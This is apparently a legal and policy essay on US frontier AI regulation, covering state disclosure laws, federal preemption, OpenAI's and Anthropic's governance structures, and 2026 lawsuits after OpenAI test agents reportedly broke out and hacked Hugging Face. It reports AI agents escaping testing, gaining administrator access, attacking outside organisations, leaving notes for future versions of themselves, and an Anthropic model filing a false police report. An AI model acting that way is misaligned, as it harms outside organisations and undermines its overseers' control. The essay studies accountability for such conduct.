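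xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their training data summaries without apparent difficulty. SB 53 is less exposed to this claim because it lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

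SB 53 may be less safe from a free speech challenge, because a developer's assessment of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon is partly an opinion, whereas the size of a dataset is a fact. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld a block on a California rule that made online businesses assess whether their products exposed children to harmful content, partly because the rule compelled opinions on a controversial subject. California could reply that SB 53 requires a company to describe physical dangers from its own product, much as a chemical plant has to describe what might leak. California's argument seems stronger, and the duty to follow a framework regulates conduct rather than speech in any case.

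The judges appeared skeptical of xAI at a hearing on November 18, when they cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Ten days later they had not published a decision, Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

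### Federal preemption

Congress could override the state laws whatever the courts decide about speech, because federal law displaces conflicting state law (preemption). The president can't do this alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money.

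The order did not repeal any laws, but federal pressure can work without a statute. Utah's HB 286, which would have required safety plans and incident reports from the same large developers, passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

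The industry argues for preemption on the grounds that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned in a December debate that states could define AI products differently and that smaller businesses would suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This complaint is fair when applied to the hundreds of AI bills that states consider each year, but much weaker against SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, which share their main definitions and barely affect small businesses. All three also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard once the state has approved that standard.

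A better argument for federal law is that an AI catastrophe would cross state borders. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, accepted in the same debate that the federal government should handle such risks. But he called three years "a lifetime in AI" and objected to a proposal that would freeze state laws for that long.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. All three state laws cover transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois's also requires audits. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version that would set a federal minimum and keep more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends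 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's version would also require more incident reporting, and that Obernolte has not agreed to her version.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and President Trump could veto the bill. The bill would also have to specify who decides whether a state law is "more protective". The comparison would be difficult if, for example, a state required reports within 72 hours but no audits, while the federal law required audits but allowed 15 days for reports.

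## Safety duties built into the company's legal form

Some safety duties would survive even if Congress overrode every state AI law, because they come from the documents that set up a company and determine who runs it. The directors of an ordinary American company work mainly for its shareholders, who will seldom want it to shelve its best model. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted unusual legal structures that give their directors other priorities, at least on paper.

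### Three legal forms and who enforces them

A charity has no owners. It must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents, and its directors can't share the money among themselves. The people it exists to help usually can't sue it, partly because there may be millions of them, so the state's attorney general enforces the purpose for the public.

A public benefit corporation has owners and can make a profit for them. Delaware, whose company law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors meet this requirement if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision, and don't choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. This gives them broad discretion, and a board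 could pass the test whether it released a risky model or held it back.

Under the statute, only shareholders can sue over the balance, so the people affected have no claim of their own. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares. OpenAI is not yet listed, and 2 percent of it would be worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation reported in Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. A listing would let many more investors sue, but few people who buy $2 million of shares in an AI company want it to slow down.

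The third form is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, such as the children of someone who has died, and those people can sue the trustees for doing it badly. A purpose trust serves a goal rather than particular people, so somebody else must have the right to enforce it. Such a trust can own a special share that carries the right to elect a company's directors, so the trustees can influence the company without running it.

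### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the charity's board kept control. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit.

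In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of this structure, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, recounts that the company had proposed in December 2024 to become a typical public benefit corporation alongside an entirely separate charity that would have no explicit role in AI safety.

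The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring plan, but instead they negotiated for nearly a year. In the October 2025 recapitalization, which reorganized OpenAI's ownership, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation. It also kept special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors.

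The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and Delaware obtained nearly the same ones. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not what a decision would cost shareholders. This is much stricter than the balancing that Delaware normally requires. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee must also, in effect, approve the company's safety decisions, and it can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

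OpenAI could drop a promise in a safety framework on its own, but the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI has agreed with a state to keep a board committee on safety, whereas the signers of the White House Accord said only that they believed they should have one.

But the new rule puts the mission first only on "safety and security issues", which the memorandum doesn't define, while the old operating agreement put it first in everything. A decision to launch a product a month before a rival could count as commercial, as a safety matter or as both. The Foundation's board can also give up its special shares. It must tell California's attorney general 21 days before it consents to a change of control. The attorney general would have time to go to court but has no veto.

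A director can also consider only the mission without putting safety first. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI has argued that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. A director who sincerely believes this could approve a risky release without thinking about money.

### How the terms have worked so far

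Most of what outsiders know comes from a term-by-term review by Not For Private Gain (2026), published in September, and from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

| What OpenAI agreed to | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The rule is in the company's charter, but no record of how directors apply it is public |
| The safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Its chair testified that it had formally requested two delays |
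| A second Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, stays off the company's board | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on September 9, 2026 |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | The coalition found no sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its progress toward the mission | It had published none by September, about a month before the first was due |

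The two delays are the best evidence that the terms have an effect. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that its requests for more information had delayed other models too, and that nobody had resisted. He didn't say which models or how long they waited. If the delays were short and inexpensive, they are weak evidence of what would happen if the committee tried to hold back a model for a year.

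The Hugging Face attack was a harder test for the committee. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the hacking evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required", the coalition reports. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew. Its best-defined power, to halt a release, would not have helped, because the agents broke out during testing. Its broader authority also covers model development, but part-time directors can hardly use it if staff don't tell them something is wrong.

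Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. When asked at the trial whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That reasonably describes who does the research, but the Foundation is supposed to check the company's work. According to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them are overseeing a company they also help direct.

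The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate before halting a model. At the end of 2025 it held about $140 billion of OpenAI equity, plus rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times the roughly $41 million it gave away in 2025. Its directors are not allowed to weigh that loss in safety decisions, but it would be hard to prove that they had.

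That difficulty may explain how the attorneys general have proceeded. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said she was "not shy" about suing (Delaware Public Media, *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, 2025). A year later her office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's suit over the attack names the Foundation as a defendant, but its two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). It is much easier for a prosecutor to compare a company's public statements with its conduct than to show what its directors had in mind.

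### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Attorneys general have traditionally been almost the only people who can enforce a charity's purpose. Courts make exceptions for a charity's own directors and sometimes for donors who attached conditions to their gifts. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, but he left its board in 2018, so his 2024 lawsuit had to rely on his gifts. He argued that the gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI breached it by enriching its executives and investors. OpenAI replied that he had attached no conditions to the money.

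Musk wanted the court to undo the recapitalization, remove Altman and order the return of a sum that press reports put at $134 billion to $150 billion. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims.

The law gave Musk three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury found that any harm to him occurred before those dates. The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), shows that the jurors answered no other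 questions. The trial therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI breached it.

Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Even if he loses again, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act. State law gives the attorney general ten years to bring a claim over charitable assets, and Bonta's agreement not to oppose the recapitalization depends on OpenAI having given him accurate information.

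The case offers good reasons both for and against letting private people enforce a charity's purpose. The public learned about the committee's two delays only because Musk forced OpenAI's leaders to testify under oath. But he also owns a competing AI company and would have gained enormously from crippling OpenAI. Campaigners with no such interest can do much less. A coalition of California groups asked Bonta to revisit his agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project, but he is free to ignore them.

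### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has never been a charity. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust intended to have five trustees. Anthropic's October 26, 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes how the trust will share power with the company's founders.

The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Through a company called Founder LLC, the seven co-founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that ordinary shareholders will have the other 49.9 percent between them, however many shares they buy. The trustees and the founders can therefore choose the entire board without any votes from the public.

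This structure should protect Anthropic from investors who want it to hurry. The filing warns them that the structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The warning also protects the company, because anyone who buys shares after reading it will have trouble complaining later.

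Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is also one of the seven founders and the chief executive's sister. A rule meant to free the company from its investors has here given its management more influence.

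The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they don't lose money when the company holds back a model. But it is hard to say who they answer to. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and the public has no say. Under the original terms, the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust. Someone injured by one of Anthropic's models could sue the company for negligence, but could not make the trustees explain why they had kept its directors in office.

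Shareholders can also restrain the trustees by amending the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders do this without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time. Fortune's account of the 2026 filing confirms that the trust can still be amended, though the exact rule may have changed. If the founders' 50.1 percent counts toward such a vote, no amendment could pass without them, and they would need relatively few other shareholders to pass one of their own.

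### What happens when safety is expensive

Supporters of these structures argue that they can bind a company against its own commercial interests. OpenAI's history gives them some evidence. Its leaders spent a long time trying to loosen the charity's control, and investors stayed away because of it, both of which would be unlikely if that control had been worthless. Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony about the two delays suggests that Weissman overstated the point.

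The best-known test went badly, though. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without the staff. Anthropic's trustees might face the same problem if they replaced the directors over a model that the founders and most employees wanted to release.

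Critics also object that a duty to "humanity" leaves insiders in charge, because humanity can't sue to enforce it. This objection is more persuasive against Anthropic than against OpenAI. OpenAI's directors mostly oversee themselves, but two elected attorneys general can demand documents from them and take them to court. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company's profits, but mainly the company and its investors have the legal means to challenge them.

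Anthropic could narrow that gap without giving up the trust. The law of purpose trusts allows the trust's founders to name an enforcer. Anthropic could choose someone outside the company, with no stake in it or its rivals, who could inspect the trustees' records and sue them for neglecting the trust's purpose. The shareholders' power to amend the trust would also have to exclude the enforcer's role, or they could remove the enforcer to stop a lawsuit.

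## Who can enforce a duty to the public

A company can't be left to choose who enforces its duties to the public, though Anthropic could choose someone to enforce its trust. A state's attorney general usually enforces these public duties. In 2026 the attorneys general of ten states sued OpenAI, mostly under laws written long before AI agents were a concern. Advocacy groups have sued too, but a private group must first show standing, meaning enough of a stake in the case to bring it. An attorney general doesn't need to show this, because the law already authorizes the office to sue for the public.

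### Public nuisance

In California, something is a nuisance if it harms people's health, offends the senses or obstructs the use of property. It is a public nuisance if it affects a whole community, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, so a judge weighs the harm against the social value of what the defendant was doing. The state must also show that the defendant helped to create the nuisance, but doesn't have to show that the defendant broke a specific safety rule. If the state wins, the judge can order the defendant to stop and to remove the danger (abatement).

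A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it caused them a special injury that the rest of the public didn't suffer. Hugging Face, which had to rebuild its machines, could probably sue, but someone who is only worried about the next attack could not.

These elements are so broad that much depends on the court. Lead paint was legal in American homes until 1978, and it poisons children who swallow the dust. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued companies that had made the paint, and nine other cities and counties later joined. In *People v. ConAgra*, the trial judge found that three companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, and ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing it. The plaintiffs did not have to prove which company's paint was in which home. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the finding but limited the fund to homes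 built before 1951, because it found too little evidence of promotion after that. The companies settled for $305 million.

Oklahoma tried the same approach against Johnson & Johnson over the marketing of opioid painkillers. A trial judge ordered the company to pay $465 million, but in 2021 the state's Supreme Court threw out the award by five votes to one. The majority reasoned that the company had sold a lawful product and had no control over it after the sale. It also thought the trial judge had taken on a policy problem that belonged to the legislature.

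Oklahoma's statute defines a public nuisance in almost the same words as California's, and both cases concerned companies that promoted a dangerous product. The outcomes differed mainly because the judges disagreed about what courts should do. Even lead paint companies didn't always lose, as Rhode Island's highest court rejected a similar case against them in 2008.

California's case against OpenAI avoids some of the problems that sank Oklahoma's. OpenAI was running the agents when they broke into other companies' servers, so it can't argue that it had already sold them to someone else. It also can't defend the break-ins as the sale of a lawful product. On the balancing test, according to IBTimes UK, the state argues that careless testing could hurt so many companies, public bodies and people online that its benefits to society can't justify it.

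The "considerable number of people" requirement may be harder to meet. The agents got into a handful of organizations, and most of those organizations' users noticed nothing. California therefore has to rely on the danger to everyone else with an internet connection. Courts have accepted danger alone before, for example by treating gunpowder stored in a town as a nuisance even though it had not exploded. But OpenAI can reply that it has since removed the danger. The state's answer is the escape on September 20, which happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. That agent reached an outside chatbot, according to the complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

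Florida's nuisance claim looks more like the opioid case, because it concerns a product that millions of people choose to use. In 2001 a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance case against gun makers, partly because they didn't control what buyers did with the guns. OpenAI has more control than a gun maker, because it operates the computers that run ChatGPT and can change the product or close an account at any time. That gives Florida a decent reply, but a judge who agrees with the Oklahoma court may still think legislators should address the problem.

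### California's Unfair Competition Law

Despite its name, the Unfair Competition Law has little to do with competition. It bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices separately, so a plaintiff has to prove only one of the three.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court let a private company use the statute against shops that sold cigarettes to minors, although the criminal ban on those sales gave private parties no right to sue. Officials use the statute in the same way. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses several defendants of distributing computer code for 3D-printed guns in violation of two sections of the Civil Code, and adds an unfair competition claim. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also enforce the statute, and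 San Francisco's city attorney joined that suit.

A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to find a customer who believed a company's statement and lost money. California can therefore use OpenAI's safety promises against it, even though most people never read them. The state can point out that OpenAI gave assurances that it kept its tests under strict control while it wasn't running its monitoring system.

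Some courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm to consumers against its usefulness, while others require the plaintiff to connect the unfairness to a policy that the legislature has adopted. Under the second test, SB 53 could help a plaintiff even where OpenAI didn't violate it, because the legislature passed it to make frontier AI development safer. OpenAI could argue that SB 53 counts against the plaintiff, because legislators considered the subject and chose not to ban risky tests. But California's courts have held that a practice is protected from an unfair competition claim only if the legislature clearly permits it, and not banning a practice doesn't meet that standard.

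### The suits

Four sets of lawsuits ask courts to change how developers build or test their models.

| | Florida | Eight other states | California | Four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | June 1 | October 14 | November 16 | November 12 |
| Defendants | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | OpenAI | OpenAI's company and its Foundation | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business |
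| Main claims | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | Violations of consumer protection laws | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Unfair competition |
| Order sought | Limits on ChatGPT and, by a later motion, no new models without outside oversight | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values | Changes to how OpenAI tests and monitors models | No models more capable than each company's current best |
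| Money sought | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages and profits | Penalties | $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and profits | None |
| Status in mid-November | Motion pending | Pending | No ruling | No response or ruling |

Florida's suit is the broadest. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides, addicted children and caused users to lose critical thinking skills. It also alleges that OpenAI's advertisements didn't mention that the chatbot can be wrong. The state names Altman personally because, it says, he chose which features to launch. It disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims.

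Florida's September motion goes well beyond chatbots, asking the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It resumed training on October 1. The motion was still pending in November, so the only restraint up to then had been the company's own decision.

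The eight states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The order these states want on self-improving models would be hard to write, because a court can punish a company for disobeying an order only if the order was clear, and "aligned with human values" is very unclear.

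California's case is narrower and probably better. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office focuses on what OpenAI does inside its own research environment. It alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. The office makes these allegations on "information and belief", which is how lawyers plead facts they can't yet prove from their own knowledge.

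The most important new fact in the complaint is that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Rijo (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* that the company had told the public about 27 of those incidents. Only some of the 80-plus incidents were attacks on outsiders, but the state's press release obscures this by calling them all "cyber incidents".

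The public knows that number because officials can demand information before they sue. In August, several states asked OpenAI for all its material on earlier intrusions by its models, including notes that models left for future versions of themselves (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California followed with subpoenas. It now complains that OpenAI provided mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has cooperated. A private plaintiff normally gets no documents until after filing a case, and often not until a judge has refused to dismiss it.

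The nonprofit plaintiffs want the most. They are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at more than one company, including an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police and an OpenAI agent's attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico.

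Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including trying to build superintelligence and using AI systems to improve themselves. The nonprofits can't easily bring a public nuisance claim, because they would have to show a special injury, so they argue instead that creating a nuisance is an unlawful business practice. Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026) reports that they also cite AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming the AI.

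Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants' own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four. His forecast is awkward for Anthropic, but it isn't a legal admission. A judge would need evidence that a particular practice is unlawful. Amodei's estimate covers everything that could go wrong with AI, including what other companies and governments do.

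### What counts as one violation

California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The statute doesn't define a violation, so the same summer could cost OpenAI almost nothing or a large sum:

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum penalty for each defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |
| Incidents that OpenAI had made public | 27 | $67,500 |
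| Losses of control that it admitted to the state | 80 | $200,000 |
| Agents that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered | 17,600 | $44 million |

With two named defendants, California could collect twice these amounts. But even $400,000 might not cover the cost of the lawsuit, and it would be negligible for a company that investors value at $852 billion.

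I doubt a court would count all 17,600 actions. OpenAI's alleged wrong was its decision to run dangerous tests without proper monitoring, and an agent's individual commands weren't separate business practices. A count of eighty seems more natural, or fewer if many of the incidents were harmless.

The deception claim could produce much larger penalties, because a court can count each misleading message as a violation. In 2020 a California judge found that Johnson & Johnson had misled doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. He counted 275,195 violations, mostly brochures and other marketing, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or about $344 million. An appeals court cut this to $302 million because the state hadn't shown what sales staff said in conversations. If California could show that OpenAI made a misleading safety statement to a million people in the state,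 the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. The judge could set a much lower figure, since the law requires courts to consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was, as well as the defendant's wealth.

California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the unlawful practices. This may recover little, because OpenAI isn't paid to run hacking tests, and tracing later sales to one careless experiment would be very difficult. The order on testing and monitoring is therefore likely to matter more than the money. OpenAI couldn't simply pay fines and ignore the order, because a judge can keep raising the fines on a company that disobeys.

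### What private plaintiffs must show

A plaintiff in federal court needs a real injury of their own. The leading recent case began when a dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a credit report from TransUnion wrongly flagged him as a possible terrorist. TransUnion had put similar alerts in the files of 8,185 people. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody had read the false alerts in their files and so the alerts had not injured them.

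*TransUnion v. Ramirez* would defeat most claims for damages by people whom a developer put at risk but didn't harm. The Court was more open to suits for an order to prevent a future injury, but the danger must be imminent and substantial. An Ohio resident who fears that an AI agent will one day attack her hospital would find that hard to show. The rule comes from the Constitution, so Congress can't change it by passing a statute that lets everybody sue.

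State courts don't have to follow the federal rule, which is one reason a group seeking to stop AI development would choose the Superior Court in San Francisco. California used to let anyone sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Some lawyers abused this by suing thousands of small businesses, such as car repair shops and nail salons, over trivial violations and offering to settle. In 2004 voters passed a measure that requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over. Those who meet this requirement can get only a court order and the return of what they lost, not the $2,500 penalties.

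An advocacy group rarely buys anything from the company it wants to sue, so its loss may not be obvious. In 2023, California's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an organization can lose money by diverting paid staff to respond to a threat to its mission, as long as the work wasn't just preparation for the lawsuit. Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened doctors who referred patients outside its network, and the court held that the 200 to 250 hours of staff time the association spent responding could count as such a loss.

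The nonprofits rely on this rule. They allege that they moved resources from other planned work to deal with the harms threatened by each company's models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, may have the easier argument, because staff who deal with runaway agents aren't doing its usual work. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI dangers, so a judge may ask what it would otherwise have been doing. The groups also need to connect their spending to each of the five developers, because a report on OpenAI's agents doesn't show that Meta caused them any expense.

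The nonprofits' case would be much weaker in federal court. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a similar theory from a group of doctors who opposed an abortion drug, reasoning that an organization can't create standing by spending money on a cause. If the developers moved the case to federal court and the judge found no standing, the judge would usually send it back to state court in San Francisco.

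### Citizen suits

A legislature can also let private people enforce a duty to the public directly. The three state AI laws don't do this for their safety duties, but American environmental laws have done it since 1970.

The Clean Water Act, for example, lets citizens sue polluters. A factory needs a permit that sets numerical limits on its pollution, and it must regularly report what it discharges. A citizen who finds a violation must give the company and the government 60 days' notice before suing. If the government is already pursuing the company in court, the citizen generally can't sue. Otherwise the citizen can ask the court for an order to comply and for penalties, which go to the Treasury. The court can also make the polluter pay the citizen's legal fees.

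A company in South Carolina exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. Environmental groups sued, and the trial judge imposed a penalty of $405,800, although he found no proof that the mercury had harmed the river. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the groups had standing to sue because some members had stopped fishing and swimming there for fear of pollution.

This would be difficult to copy for frontier AI. People who lived near the river used it, but the danger from an escaped agent is spread over everyone. The environmental groups could also prove most of their case from the company's own reports, by comparing two numbers. Citizens can't make a similar comparison when a developer promises in its safety framework to "consider additional safeguards", and developers send their incident reports to California in confidence.

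A citizen suit could work for the simpler duties. Anyone can tell whether a developer has published its framework or, in Illinois from 2028, its auditor's report. A legislature could let private people enforce those duties in state court after notifying the attorney general, and leave officials to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. This would cost the state little, and it would help when an attorney general was too busy or unwilling to act.

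California's Proposition 65 shows the risks of going further. It requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that can cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone can sue in the public interest without having been injured, and the person who sues keeps a quarter of the penalty. This has led some companies to remove dangerous ingredients, but it has also produced a small industry of lawyers who make their living from settlements, and warning signs in so many parking garages and coffee shops that people ignore them. Sending the whole penalty to the state, just as Clean Water Act penalties go to the federal government, reduces the incentive to sue for money.

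### Whether officials pick on one company

OpenAI says California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading developers have run into. This objection has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, and no state has sued either of them over it.

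Being singled out is a weak legal defense, even if other companies did the same thing. A company generally has to show that officials chose it for a forbidden reason, such as its owners' religion or its criticism of the government. OpenAI's agents also did the most serious known damage, which is an ordinary reason to start with OpenAI. Bonta may also act against other companies, since he said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

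The objection is stronger as a point about incentives. California built much of its case from OpenAI's own disclosures, so a developer that kept quiet about its escaped agents might conclude that silence was the better choice. The state can answer that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the incidents and that the suit is partly about the rest, but this gives a company that has disclosed none little reason to start. This is another reason to make every developer report losses of control that hurt nobody, since a company that disclosed them would then no longer be an easier target than its rivals.

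Officials can also decide not to sue, and outsiders usually can't force them to. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general who wants a future in California politics has reasons to leave those companies alone. Bonta sued anyway, but a successor might not. Other states can sue under their own laws, which helps, but OpenAI may then face different demands from ten courts.

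### Whether private groups can speak for everyone

Nobody elected Public Citizen, but if it wins its freeze, the order will also bind people who never joined the case. Some of them might badly want the next model, such as a patient waiting for a drug that the model could help discover.

Other private plaintiffs have sued AI developers for slowing down. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google illegally restrained competition by agreeing to "pace the frontier". The same companies are also defending themselves against a group that accuses them of failing to stop.

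However, the plaintiffs can only ask for a freeze, and a judge who thinks it would do more harm than good can refuse it or order something smaller. A private group is also less likely than an official to drop a case because the defendant pays a lot of tax. The worry is more serious if the case settles, because the nonprofits and the companies would choose the terms between them. But a settlement wouldn't stop an attorney general from suing for better terms.

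### Whether courts would be making national policy

A single judge in San Francisco could stop five of the world's leading AI developers from building better models anywhere. The case law gives some support to the objection that judges shouldn't make this kind of decision. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let several states use federal nuisance law to limit power companies' carbon emissions. Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency, which the Court thought better equipped than individual judges to weigh the science and the economic costs. California courts can also decline to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law when doing so would require them to settle complex economic policy.

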